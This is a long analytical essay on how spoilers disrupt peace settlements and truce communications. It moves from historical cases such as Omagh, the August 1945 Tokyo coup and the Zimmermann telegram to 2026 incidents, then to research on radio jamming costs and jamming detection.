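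Reiter writes that spoiling contributed to this change in Israeli opinion and to the election result, after which Israel spent much more on security and relations deteriorated. "Contributed" seems the right word, because the margin was so narrow that the bombings or any of several other things could easily have decided the election. For instance, an Israeli military campaign in Lebanon that April led some Arab citizens of Israel to withhold their votes from Peres.

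The sequence fits the model in *Sabotaging the Peace*, in which attacks do more damage when the other side's leader looks strong enough to prevent them. Arafat looked weaker in 1994, when the process survived the bombings, than after the 1996 Palestinian election. But other things had changed by the 1996 bombings. Rabin, a former general whom many Israelis trusted on security, was dead, and an Israeli election was three months away. Voters angered by the 1994 bombings had no immediate chance to replace the government.

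Hamas's intent is less certain than the order of events. Sabotage is a natural explanation because Hamas openly opposed the accords, but it also described the 1996 bombings as revenge for Ayyash, and it may have had both motives. For an Israeli deciding whether to trust Arafat, Hamas's motive mattered less than what the Palestinian Authority had done to stop the attacks. The Authority arrested hundreds of Hamas members after the bombings, but many Israelis had already concluded that it was unwilling or unable to control Hamas.

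The peace process continued after the bombings. Netanyahu's government signed an agreement on Hebron in January 1997 and another at Wye River in October 1998. Talks on a final settlement failed at Camp David in July 2000, and a new uprising began that September. By then the two sides had many grievances over settlement building, delayed withdrawals and continued violence, so no single attack can explain the outcome.

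### Omagh

The parties to the conflict in Northern Ireland reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998, and in May 71% of voters there approved it. On 15 August a car bomb in the town of Omagh killed 29 people, more than any other single attack in Northern Ireland during the conflict. The bombers belonged to the Real IRA, whose members had split from the Provisional IRA the year before because they opposed the peace process.

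The agreement survived. Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Provisional IRA, condemned the bombing. Within days the Real IRA announced it was suspending its attacks. In September Adams held his first face-to-face talks with David Trimble, the unionist leader who was to head the new government.

One explanation is that unionists learned little about Sinn Féin from the bombing. The Real IRA had publicly broken away, so it would have wanted to attack whether or not Adams was sincere. Adams's condemnation was also informative, because republican leaders had usually avoided condemning republican bombings. Israeli voters in 1996 had more reason to see the attacks as a test of Arafat, because he had just won an election and had a police force.

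The timing also differed, since voters in Northern Ireland had approved the agreement before the bombing, while Israelis voted soon after the attacks. The Omagh dead included both Catholics and Protestants, which made it harder for either community to see the bombing as an attack by the other. These explanations all predict the same outcome, so one case can't show which mattered most.

The Real IRA's intentions are also partly unclear. It opposed the settlement, but callers phoned in warnings before the explosion. The warnings gave the wrong location, so police moved people towards the bomb. The group later said that it had not meant to kill civilians. If so, the attack did the bombers more damage than they had expected, and the public revulsion that followed may have depended on a mistake.

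The Good Friday Agreement survived the Omagh bombing, but the new government did not take office until December 1999, mainly because unionists and republicans disagreed about when the Provisional IRA should disarm. This dispute between parties to the agreement held up the settlement longer than the bombing did. Reiter treats the agreement as having remained intact, while Findley lists Northern Ireland among the places where spoilers wrecked peace agreements. Both can be right, since a loyalist strike brought down an earlier power-sharing government in 1974.

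### The US-Iran talks of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 the United States and Iran called off planned talks in Switzerland. The two countries had reached an interim deal that halted a war begun on 28 February, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. The deal was also supposed to end the fighting in Lebanon between Israel and Hezbollah, an Iran-backed armed movement, but neither Israel nor Hezbollah had signed it.

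An Associated Press report on ABC7 Chicago, *Talks between the US and Iran called off because of fighting* (2026), gives a fairly clear sequence of events. Heavy fighting broke out in southern Lebanon, and Israel said an attack on a tank had killed four of its soldiers. Israel launched strikes in southern and eastern Lebanon, and Lebanon's health ministry said at least 21 people had died. Iranian officials then did not travel to Switzerland, and the US vice president, JD Vance, postponed his trip. The White House had earlier blamed logistics, but officials speaking anonymously said Iran had insisted the fighting stop first.

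Israel accused Hezbollah of violating the ceasefire. Hezbollah said it had responded to an Israeli violation, after Israeli troops tried to advance around a hilltop overlooking the town of Nabatiyeh. The report does not establish that either side meant to stop the talks. The hilltop was valuable in itself, and Israel had said it would keep troops in southern Lebanon for as long as its security required. A fight over local ground could have had the same effect on the talks as deliberate sabotage.

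Iran's own choice also mattered, because the fighting did not prevent its delegation from travelling. Iran may have doubted that Washington could restrain Israel, or it may have used the fighting to press its existing demand that Israel withdraw from Lebanon. Two regional officials said that Pakistan was "stunned" by Iran's decision, which suggests that other governments had expected the talks to go ahead.

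This case is harder to classify than Omagh because both sides have allies. In *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, Ogutcu Fu (2020) argues that states that intervene in a civil war continue to influence their wartime allies after an agreement. How much each government can infer from an attack by the other's ally depends on whether the other government could have prevented it, as with South's commander and the smuggling ring.

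The interruption was short. Later on 19 June, three officials said Israel and Hezbollah had agreed to renew their ceasefire, with Qatar, the United States and Iran as mediators. A Hezbollah official would not confirm that the ceasefire was in place, and Israel's military spokesman said the military's orders had not changed. By 21 June an Iranian delegation was in Switzerland for what a US official later called the "Lake Lucerne Summit", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US says attacks halted, talks scheduled in Qatar*.

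A week later, Iran stayed away from technical talks planned for 28 June, citing recent attacks on its territory and unmet conditions, including uncertainty about access to its unfrozen funds. A US official replied that nothing had been cancelled. The same day, US officials said the two countries had agreed to stop their attacks and meet in Qatar. By this stage, the main difficulties Iran named were between the two governments themselves. They had also planned a hotline to manage incidents in the Strait of Hormuz, but as of 27 June it was not working.

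## Historical cases of attacks on the messages themselves

Violent spoilers usually attack people rather than messages. In the cases below, someone forged an order, read a telegram, slipped in a private message or broke into a warning system. For some of these cases, surviving documents show what the disruptor wanted and what each side knew at the time.

### Tokyo, 14–15 August 1945

On 14 August 1945 the Japanese government accepted the Allies' terms, and Emperor Hirohito recorded a speech announcing the surrender, to be broadcast at noon the next day. That night a group of army officers tried to stop the broadcast.

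They were too late to stop the acceptance itself, which the Foreign Ministry had already sent abroad through neutral countries that evening. The next morning, before the emperor's speech aired, Washington officially notified General MacArthur in Manila, in an uncoded message that *surrender on the air* reproduces.

The officers threatened the link between Tokyo and its own forces, on which the stand-down depended. The surrender documents in Truman's *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* include a general order in which Imperial General Headquarters told all its commanders, at home and abroad, to cease hostilities at once, lay down their arms and stay where they were. The Allies relied on Japanese commanders to obey their own headquarters. If units had fought on because they had not received the order, the Allies could have mistaken this for bad faith.

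An extract from Ian Toll's *Twilight of the Gods* in TIME describes the plot. Kenji Hatanaka and Jiro Shiizaki, two officers at the army ministry, told a regiment of the Imperial Guards that the high command wanted the palace sealed. When the Guards' commander, Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, refused to join them, the plotters shot him. They then forged an order in Mori's name, stamped it with his official seal, cut the palace phone lines and closed the gates.

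Blocking communication made the forgery more effective. The seal was genuine, so the guards had no reason to doubt the document itself. Mori could no longer disown the order, and without telephones the guards could not easily check with anyone else.

According to The Japan Times, nearly 1,000 soldiers held the palace grounds for six hours from 2 a.m., hoping to seize the two records that carried the speech. Other detachments occupied the main radio stations.

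The search failed partly because the searchers were unlucky and poorly prepared. The records were in a safe in the maze of rooms under the palace. The searchers didn't know the layout, could barely read the old-fashioned signs, and had to use flashlights because an air raid had blacked out the city. A chamberlain, Yoshihiro Tokugawa, later became famous for keeping the records from them. The second copy gave little protection because it was in the same building as the first.

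The plotters also had a coordination problem. The guards cooperated because they believed a wider revolt had begun and the Eastern Army was coming to join it. But no general or admiral joined. General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the Eastern Army, surrounded the palace with a full division, and the ringleaders gave up at 8 a.m. Hatanaka asked for ten minutes on the radio to explain himself, and the authorities refused.

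The broadcast went out at noon. The evening before, an announcer had told the whole country to be near a radio, and the government had arranged electricity for districts that would normally have had none. Toll writes that both the plotters and the authorities knew no revolt could succeed after the emperor had spoken. Every commander could have learned from separate orders that he was to stop fighting, but because the message was broadcast, each also knew that all the others had heard it, and an officer who wanted to fight on could no longer hope that his neighbours hadn't.

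Destroying the recordings would probably have delayed the surrender rather than prevented it, because the emperor could have recorded the speech again. Holding the emperor for several days would have been far more dangerous, since nobody else could have ordered the surrender with the same authority.

### An order that arrived and was not believed

The commander at Atsugi, a naval airfield about 25 miles southwest of Tokyo, received the surrender order intact and rejected it. *A Divine Nation Does Not Surrender!*, an article published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes this revolt by the Navy's 302nd Air Group.

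The commander, Captain Yasuna Kozono, believed that a divine emperor could not surrender. *A Divine Nation Does Not Surrender!* explains that when Kozono learned on 11 August of the decision to surrender, he concluded that the emperor's advisers had deceived him. After the broadcast on 15 August, Kozono told his officers this and announced that the group would fight on. He had 1,000 men, hoped for another 3,500 from neighbouring units, and had about 130 aircraft, many out of action.

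Repeating the broadcast would not have helped, because Kozono expected to hear it whether the emperor was sincere or deceived. For example, suppose an officer at Atsugi thinks there is a 30% chance that the emperor truly wants to surrender. If the broadcast is equally likely either way, hearing it leaves his estimate at 30%. An order from the Navy would not have helped either, because Kozono thought its leaders were partly to blame.

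The officers needed a source outside the chain of command they distrusted. On 20 August two of them, including a leading hardliner, met Prince Takamatsu, the emperor's younger brother. The prince told them that surrender was the emperor's own wish and suggested that they ask the emperor themselves if they still had doubts. This persuaded the hardliner. If the officer in the example thinks the prince would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, his confidence that it is true rises from 30% to 79%. The prince's suggestion probably made him more convincing, since the officers could have exposed a lie by asking the emperor.

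The prince's word and Kozono's relapse of malaria both helped end the revolt. By the time the senior officers gave up on 21 August, doctors had sedated Kozono and sent him to hospital. About 80 junior airmen refused to give up and flew 34 aircraft to two other bases. Officers at one base persuaded them to return, and officers at the other slashed the aircraft's tyres.

The Navy had meanwhile disrupted the rebels' communications. Kozono had radioed the entire fleet, rejecting its leadership, but the Navy suppressed much of the transmission and no other unit joined him. His men then dropped leaflets over bases and cities, also without result. It isn't clear how much the radio blocking mattered, because most of the commanders Kozono approached before the surrender had declined to commit themselves.

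The Navy avoided force at Atsugi because it feared that a battle would escalate and that the Americans would find out. The first American occupation troops were due to land at the airfield there. A typhoon delayed them until 28 August, which gave the Japanese just enough time to clear up after the revolt.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would provide money and support Mexico in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The disruptor was Britain, which wanted the United States as an ally.

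On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany could then send messages overseas only by radio, which anyone could pick up, or over the cables of neutral countries. Sweden carried some of its messages, and the United States let German diplomats send coded messages over its diplomatic line so that they could discuss peace with President Wilson. Both routes passed through places where Britain could copy the messages.

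Zimmermann's telegram left Berlin on 16 January over the American line, which ran through London. Codebreakers at the British Admiralty had read part of it by the next day. The German embassy in Washington then forwarded it to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, in an older code that the British knew better. A British agent obtained a copy in Mexico City.

The message arrived complete, so neither Germany nor Mexico could tell that anything was wrong. Cutting the cables had blocked some of Germany's communication, but it mattered more because it moved messages onto lines where Britain could read them. A side that loses one channel should therefore ask who can listen to the channel that still works.

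Exposing the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, allowed Britain to influence the United States, which was not a party to the offer. Stopping the telegram in London would have achieved little, since Germany had other routes and Mexico might have refused anyway. It would also have meant interfering with an American diplomatic line.

But exposing the telegram could have revealed that Britain was reading American diplomatic traffic. The copy from Mexico City gave Britain a cover story. American officials found the coded message in the telegraph company's files in Washington, and an American diplomat in London decoded it with British help. Newspapers published the text on 1 March. Many Americans suspected a British forgery until Zimmermann admitted two days later that the telegram was real.

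Germany investigated the leak and suspected betrayal more than a broken code. Another advantage of interception is that the victim may look for a traitor and keep using the compromised channel.

The United States declared war on 6 April, but the telegram was only one reason. Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, Washington had broken off relations two days later, and submarines sank several American ships in March. The historian Barbara Tuchman's 1958 account treated the telegram as central to the American decision. In 2012, Thomas Boghardt found that it had affected American public opinion less than earlier accounts suggested.

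It is unclear whether Mexico would have accepted the offer if it had stayed secret, but there was some interest. The German minister in Mexico City reported in February that the Mexican foreign minister was willing to consider the idea and had spoken to the representative of Japan, which Zimmermann also hoped to recruit. On 14 April President Venustiano Carranza told the German minister that Mexico would stay neutral. He blamed the premature publication for ruining the alliance and left open the possibility of reviving it.

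This suggests that exposure stopped the deal, but it was also a polite way to refuse. Mexico was emerging from years of civil war, and Carranza did not control the whole country. Germany could promise money but could not get weapons past the British navy. In the stand-down game, the loss from acting without effective help would have been enormous, so Carranza would have needed to be nearly certain that Germany could deliver. Even without exposure, he probably would have declined or kept the offer in reserve in case the United States invaded. Exposure made acceptance harder, but Britain gained much more from the telegram's effect in Washington than from anything exposure prevented in Mexico.

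### The Chennault affair

In 1968 nobody blocked or altered a message. The disruptor added one.

That October, President Lyndon Johnson was close to an arrangement with North Vietnam. The United States would stop bombing the North, and the Paris peace talks would expand to include South Vietnam's government and the Communist-led National Liberation Front. Johnson announced the bombing halt on 31 October, five days before the American presidential election. Two days later, South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, said his government would not attend.

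The attack targeted the link between two allies, Washington and Saigon. Anna Chennault, a prominent Republican fundraiser, was in contact with Bui Diem, Saigon's ambassador in Washington. Johnson's administration was reading the embassy's cables and had the FBI tap its telephone. On 2 November agents heard Chennault tell the ambassador that her "boss" wanted him to "hold on, we are gonna win." The message implied that Saigon would get better terms from Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate.

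A message like this can prevent coordination by making waiting look better, even if neither side doubts the other. In the mild stand-down game, if a counter-message persuades one side that waiting is worth 3 rather than 2, that side's confidence threshold rises from 50% to 75%. If it comes to believe that waiting is worth more than the 4 each side gets from acting together, it will wait however much it trusts the other side.

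Saigon could see both offers. North Vietnam could see only that Saigon had refused to come, and had no direct way to tell whether Washington had failed to persuade its ally or had never tried. Johnson knew about the counter-message but could not easily use that knowledge. He privately told the Republican leader in the Senate that it was treason. His advisers recommended against publishing because doing so would have revealed that the United States was spying on an ally, and because they lacked proof that Nixon had personally directed Chennault. Johnson also had no cover story for his source, unlike Britain in 1917.

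Nixon denied involvement when he spoke to Johnson on 3 November. But notes that his aide H. R. Haldeman took on 22 October record instructions to keep Chennault working on South Vietnam and a question about other ways to "monkey wrench" Johnson's plan. John Farrell drew attention to these notes while preparing a 2017 biography of Nixon. They are good evidence that Nixon wanted to obstruct the talks, though they don't establish what persuaded Thieu.

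Ken Hughes and Farrell treat the affair as serious sabotage. Luke Nichter, in a 2023 history of the election, is more sceptical about both Nixon's role and the effect on Saigon. William Bundy, who worked on Vietnam in Johnson's State Department, later judged that the affair had probably not ruined a great chance for peace. Thieu had strong reasons to refuse anyway. He objected to the National Liberation Front sitting at the talks as a separate delegation, and he could guess without Chennault telling him that Nixon would suit him better than the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey.

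The disagreement is largely about how likely Thieu was to refuse without the message. Suppose the message raised the chance of refusal to 90% and could not have made him more willing to attend. If the chance would otherwise have been 80%, the probability that the message caused his refusal is one in nine. If it would have been 40%, the probability is five in nine. An intercept can show what Chennault said, but not how likely Thieu was to refuse anyway.

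Saigon agreed in late November to join the talks, after Nixon had won by less than one percentage point. The four delegations then argued about the shape of the table, and substantive talks began in January 1969. The direct delay therefore lasted weeks. It could still have affected the election, because a visible breakthrough might have helped Humphrey. It is much harder to show that the affair prolonged the war by years, since the parties took another four years to reach an agreement after all of them had joined the talks.

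### False alerts as a truce expired

The local ceasefire around Oleshky ended at midnight on 1 November 2026. About an hour earlier, Ukraine's official air-raid app began sending false warnings of radiation, chemical attacks and street fighting, according to AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026). One warned of a nuclear threat from a Russian Oreshnik missile. Hours later, an app run by Russia's emergencies ministry sent a false alert that nuclear warheads were on the way. The alert reached users in 33 of Russia's 89 regions, according to KSL's *Ukraine and Russia report fake emergency alerts after cyberattack targets apps*.

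The attackers targeted apps that the Russian and Ukrainian governments each used to reach their own public, and which carried no messages between Moscow and Kyiv. The danger was that people on one side would believe the other had launched a nuclear attack just as a truce ended.

The alerts probably did not end the truce. It was due to expire anyway, and Kyiv said Russia had refused an extension, according to One News Page's *Ukraine and Russia say air raid alert apps hit by cyberattacks* (2026). Ukrainian authorities reported Russian drone attacks in the Kherson region within hours.

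Ukraine's air force quickly blamed Russia, noting that the alerts were in Russian. The language is weak evidence, since many Ukrainians speak Russian and anyone trying to frame Russia would use it. KSL described the messages as a mixture of Russian, Ukrainian and misspelled English. A previously unknown group called Hitcore claimed responsibility, but reporters could not verify the claim or establish who the group worked for.

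A different group claimed the attack on the Russian app. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) identifies it as DC8044, which describes itself as an independent hacking community based in Kyiv. The article presents the group's attack as retaliation. If so, the group acted before anyone had established who carried out the first attack. Someone outside both governments could therefore have provoked a response whether or not Russia was involved. But there is no evidence that anyone planned this, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

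People in Ukraine could check the warnings against sirens, a separate Kyiv city app and the air force's Telegram channel, which were all working. An air force spokesman said that military commanders used separate systems, so the hackers' false warnings had not reached the people who decide whether to fire. Kyiv residents who spoke to AsiaOne had quickly realised that the messages might be fake.

A brief forgery could keep real warnings from reaching people long after it ends, if users delete the warning app or begin to ignore it. The Ukrainian app had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year, and the false alerts looked genuine and used its familiar recorded voice. The developers restored the main services within two hours. According to 24 Канал's *Разработчики приложения "Воздушная тревога" дали подробный комментарий о взломе приложения* (2026), they said that intruders had reached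 only the duty operator's control panel. They also denied rumours that the app had spread viruses or exposed users' data, and called the rumours an attempt to make people delete it.

### The Starshield dispute

Ukraine was also having trouble with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Starshield carries control signals and video between Ukrainian operators and their drones. A fault there could change how well Ukraine fought while negotiators worked on an offer, but it could not stop either side from receiving one, because Starshield doesn't carry messages between Ukraine and Russia.

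*'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that moving terminals began losing their connection overnight into 14 October, at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and unit. Ukraine then drove Starshield-connected vehicles elsewhere in Europe, where they worked normally.

That test counts against a simple equipment fault, but it does not by itself rule out Russian jamming, which would also affect terminals in Ukraine and not those farther west. The speeds are stronger evidence. They look more like a setting than interference because 161 km/h and 72 km/h are round numbers in American units, 100 and 45 miles per hour.

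If someone did set a limit, it is unclear who. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the US government controlled Starshield and decided any limits. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cited US and Western officials who said the order came from inside the White House. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink satellite access is fully back after weeklong disruption* (2026) reported that President Trump denied this and that administration officials pointed to SpaceX. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said that connections were stable again above 400 km/h.

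On 12 November, as American negotiators were meeting President Putin, President Zelensky said that a limit of 161 km/h had returned. A SpaceX official told Altman that this was false and that there had been "no change" (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). Altman could not verify Ukraine's claim. SpaceX may have changed nothing while someone else imposed a limit, but the denial may also have meant that no limit existed.

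The reported area also changed. Zelensky at first described problems along the whole front line and in occupied territory. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that by 27 November a senior Ukrainian military source was saying the limit applied only over occupied territory, which the source took as proof of a political decision. A limit that follows the front line looks deliberate. It could be meant to press Ukraine into concessions, as some Ukrainians reportedly believed, or to restrict strikes in that area for some other reason.

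If the United States meant to pressure Ukraine, the effect on a deal is uncertain. Weakening Ukraine's drones should make Ukraine more willing to stop fighting. But the United States was also the mediator. If Ukraine believes that Washington could weaken its defences during a future crisis, standing down looks more dangerous. Ukraine might then demand firmer guarantees, or refuse terms it would have accepted from a mediator it trusted.

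### Disruption that leaves no record

We know about each of these cases because something brought it to light. The Tokyo plotters occupied a palace in front of hundreds of witnesses. Britain arranged for the Zimmermann telegram to be made public, and Zimmermann confirmed that it was genuine. Chennault's messages might be dismissed as gossip today if Johnson's government had not been listening. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow gave the file to the presidential library in 1973, in an envelope he asked it to keep sealed for fifty years, but the library opened it in 1994.

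A more careful disruptor would leave much less evidence. If the smuggling ring stops one courier on the way to South and nobody finds out, North's archive will contain an offer and no reply. The archive would look the same if an accident had stopped the courier or South had ignored the offer. A historian would probably conclude that South wasn't interested.

We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often people attack messages or how often the attacks succeed. It also isn't obvious whether the cases overstate or understate how effective disruption is. Quiet successes are missing from the record, which makes disruption look less effective, but so are quiet failures, such as a forged letter that a clerk threw away. The famous cases also tend to involve governments, wars and unusually good archives, so we may learn little from them about a local truce between two commanders.

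The known failures are hard to interpret too. Carranza and Thieu both turned down the proposed arrangement, at least at first, but both had good reasons to do so even without interference, so we can't tell whether the disruption affected their decisions.

Researchers could recover some hidden cases by comparing both sides' archives message by message. If one side's records list twelve letters sent and the other's list eleven received, one probably went missing. Researchers would then need evidence from the route to tell whether an enemy stopped the letter or the courier's horse went lame.

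## Measuring jamming and telling it from ordinary loss

A radio receiver can record what was happening on the channel when a message failed, whereas an archive rarely shows why a letter went missing. Suppose the two commanders replace their couriers with radios and the smuggling ring buys a jammer. How much would the ring have to spend to stop the commanders from coordinating, and could the commanders tell jamming from a bad connection?

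### The price of blocking a message

*A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (King, Pettie and colleagues, 2012) describes a problem in which Alice must get one message to Bob over a single radio channel while Carol jams it. Sending, listening or jamming for one short time slot uses one unit of energy, and sleeping uses almost none. If Carol uses T units in total, Alice and Bob each use on the order of T^0.62 on average, although neither knows T in advance. If Carol uses 10,000 units, for example, they each use about 300, up to a constant factor.

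If Alice sends in every slot and Bob listens in every slot, Carol can keep each of them active for as many slots as she jams. They do better by sleeping through most slots and waking at random. Suppose each is awake in about 200 of 10,000 slots, so that both are awake in four on average. Carol can't tell in advance which slots they will share. If she jams half of the 10,000, two shared slots remain clear on average, and the message fails only about 14% of the time. To be sure of stopping it, she has to jam all 10,000, while Alice and Bob are each awake for only about 200.

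Carol may keep jamming after that, so the algorithm runs in rounds that get longer. Round i has two phases:

1. In the send phase, which lasts about 2^(1.62i) slots, Alice sends at random times and Bob listens at random times. If Bob gets the message, he stops.
2. In the reply phase, which lasts 2^i slots, Bob sends a complaint in every slot if he still has no message. Alice listens in about four slots chosen at random. If any of them is silent, she concludes that Bob has the message and stops. If she hears a complaint or noise every time, she goes on to the next round.

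Alice therefore treats silence as success, which reverses the usual default. This relies on King and colleagues' assumption that Carol can add noise to a channel but can't silence it. If she jams Bob's complaint, Alice hears noise and treats it as a complaint.

Carol can still fake complaints after Bob has stopped, which keeps Alice sending. The reply phase has to be long enough that faking complaints makes Carol spend a lot. The exponent 0.62 comes from balancing this attack against blocking the message. Let Alice's spending in round i grow as 2^(ai), Bob's as 2^(bi), and the length of the send phase as 2^(ci). Alice and Bob are awake together often enough only if a + b = c. If Carol blocks the message, she spends about 2^(ci) while Bob spends 2^(bi), so Bob's total is on the order of T^(b/c). If she fakes complaints, she spends about 2^(bi) while Alice spends 2^(ai), so Alice's total is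 on the order of T^(a/b). The two exponents are equal at 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

If Carol can't fake or jam Bob's replies, the exponent falls to 0.5, which gives 100 for T = 10,000. King and colleagues cite a later proof that no method can get the exponent below 0.618 when she can fake or jam his replies.

The constant factor is not small, but Bob and Alice still use far fewer units than Carol. With the probabilities in the published algorithm, if Carol jams every send slot until her 10,000 units run out, Bob uses roughly 1,500 units and Alice about 240.

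The result also depends on several assumptions. Bob must be able to verify that a message came from Alice. Carol may know the algorithm and everything the pair have done so far, but not their future random choices. If she can sense a transmission and jam it at once, random timing protects Alice only when enough other traffic hides her message. Jamming must use about as much energy per slot as sending. Most importantly, Carol must eventually run out of energy. King and colleagues had battery-powered devices in mind, and a smuggling ring with a generator might be able to jam a truce offer for as long as anyone kept sending it.

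### Why delay can be enough

Carol doesn't need to outlast Alice and Bob if their deal has a deadline. If a slot lasts one second, 10,000 units of energy let her block the channel completely for 2 hours and 47 minutes. If both sides have to stand down within two hours, she succeeds, however little energy they have used.

Extra channels shorten the delay. Chen and Zheng (2020), in *Broadcasting Competitively against Adaptive Adversary in Multi-channel Radio Networks*, show that with C channels, a jammer with a budget of T can still block all of them for T/C slots. With ten channels, Carol's 10,000 units would block all ten for about 17 minutes. Their algorithms finish in a time proportional to T/C when T is large, so much longer delays are avoidable.

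Carol can also delay Alice from learning that the message arrived. Reply phases are shorter than send phases, so Carol can make her budget last longer by letting the message through and jamming only the replies. King and colleagues show that Alice may then need on the order of T^1.62 slots to finish, or about 3 million for T = 10,000. That is less than half a minute at 9 microseconds per slot, a figure from Wi-Fi, but more than a month at one second per slot. Bob could have the offer all that time without Alice knowing, and a commander in her position might stay armed.

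### What a receiver can measure

Arjoune, Salahdine and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Jamming Attacks Detection Approach Based on Machine Learning*, treat detection as deciding whether a jammer or something else caused a dead link. They argue that one measurement is not enough, and use four that ordinary network cards can provide: the share of packets that the receiver acknowledges, the share of received packets that contain errors, the strength of the received signal, and how often the sender finds the channel busy.

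Comparing packet delivery with signal strength helps tell jamming from ordinary loss. When few packets arrive and the signal is weak, the sender may be too far away or behind a hill. Interference is a better explanation if the signal is strong.

However, the effect of jamming on measured signal strength depends on what the receiver counts as signal. A jammer adds energy, so total received power rises, while a reading of the sender's own signal may fall or disappear. Arjoune and colleagues expect signal strength to fall under attack. By contrast, the satellite-navigation monitor in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) uses total received power to detect interference. It does not use signal quality for this step because an obstruction or a disturbance in the upper atmosphere can reduce quality without any jammer. Its designers measured normal power on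 ten days spread over a year and set the alarm at 1.92 decibels from the usual level, aiming for one false alarm per million seconds, or about one every 12 days.

Frequent retransmissions can also be a sign of jamming. In a mobile network, a phone reports whether it could read each block of data, and the base station resends the blocks that failed. The detector described in *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when the share of failed blocks in a sliding window passes a threshold. In a laboratory test with pulsed noise, 38% of blocks needed at least one retransmission. That share fell to 6% when the network responded to each alarm by switching to a slower, sturdier way of encoding data.

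Hoffmann and colleagues also ran an over-the-air test, imitating jamming by rapidly weakening and restoring the signal. About 20% of blocks failed, and the detector reported jamming. An ordinary obstruction that came and went as quickly would presumably have triggered it too, since the detector responds only to block failures.

*An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) explains that a longer window makes false alarms rarer but short attacks harder to catch. Suppose 5% of blocks normally fail, independently of each other, and the alarm sounds when more than 20% of the blocks in a window fail. With a window of 20 blocks, chance alone triggers the alarm in about one window in 400. With a window of 100, chance almost never triggers it, but a burst of jamming that destroys ten blocks in a row will usually go unnoticed. Operators can choose the window and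 threshold by recording the network when they know that nobody is jamming it, but the commanders in the siege may never know when their messages are free of jamming.

*A Distributed Protocol for Detection of Packet Dropping Attack* (Sen, Chandra and colleagues, 2011) tries to detect relays that secretly discard messages. It estimates how often congestion, collisions and late forwarding would make a message seem to vanish, then attributes the remaining losses to malice. The method's weakness is that it also counts losses from any other ordinary cause as attacks.

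### How often detectors are wrong

*O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026) compared detectors on about 25 hours of recordings from a 5G test network. The eight recordings lasted from 15 minutes to 18 hours, with one to three devices connected. In six recordings, the jammer came on for a fixed 30 or 60 seconds at a time, and in the other two for a varying 10 to 30 seconds.

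Gopal and colleagues' own detector needs no examples of past attacks. It looks for readings far from the recent median, sudden jumps, and intervals in which a device returns no signal readings. Missing readings are enough to raise an alarm, but the other two signs need further evidence. Gopal and colleagues compared the detector with ten trained models: five conventional machine-learning models and five neural networks that process sequences.

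The table gives average error rates. Its last column applies them to a link where jamming is present only 1% of the time:

| Detector | Jamming missed | False alarms when nobody is jamming | Share of alarms that are real at 1% jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained method | 2.9% | 17.6% | 5% |
| Same method, tuned on known attacks | 0.8% | 4.3% | 19% |
| Best conventional model, trained on the same recording | 11.0% | 2.2% | 29% |
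| Best conventional model, trained on the other seven | 3.4% | 2.2% | 31% |
| Best neural network, trained on the same recording | 11.7% | 5.9% | 13% |
| Best neural network, trained on the other seven | 4.2% | 5.0% | 16% |

In the tests, 83% of the untrained method's alarms were real, because the jammer was on nearly half the time. On a link where jamming is rare, 19 out of 20 of its alarms would be false. Even with the best detector in the table, more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false, so a commander who treated every alarm as an attack would soon stop believing them.

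The averages also obscure a serious failure on one three-hour recording, in which the bursts varied in length. When the models were trained on the first part of that recording and tested on the last, the conventional model missed 71% of the jamming and the neural network missed 53%. The untrained method missed 4%. When the models were trained instead on the other seven recordings, including the only other one with bursts of varying length, they missed 2% or less.

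Training on more data did not always help. The trained models did worse on the 18-hour recording after training on the seven shorter recordings than after training on part of the 18-hour recording itself. Gopal and colleagues conclude that training data must cover the conditions the detector will meet, which is difficult when the attacker can choose a new pattern. The comparison also favours the trained models, because for each recording Gopal and colleagues reported whichever of the five did best on the test data.

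They consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm in military communications. For two sides trying to stand down, it is less clear which error is worse. If North mistakes a storm for sabotage, it may blame South or abandon a truce that nobody was trying to disrupt.

### What a run of losses proves

The commanders may have no such instruments and know only which messages arrived. Suppose North thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is jamming the link. Suppose also that 5% of messages go missing without a jammer and 80% with one.

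A missing message is 16 times as likely under attack as without one (0.80/0.05), so each loss multiplies the odds of an attack by 16. The odds start at 1 to 99. After one loss they are 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. After two losses in a row the probability is 72%, and after three it is 98%. Each message that arrives divides the odds by almost five.

A sequential test uses the same arithmetic but sets two limits in advance, one for declaring an attack and one for ruling it out, and continues until the evidence reaches one of them. *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (An and Weber, 2018) describes an earlier detector of this kind, which Li, Koutsopoulos and Poovendran applied to packet collisions in 2007. If North wants an error rate of about 1% for both false alarms and missed attacks, it can stop when the evidence favours one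 explanation by 99 to 1. In the example, North would declare an attack after two straight losses and rule one out after three straight deliveries. The jammer could switch on after the third delivery, so North would have to keep restarting the test.

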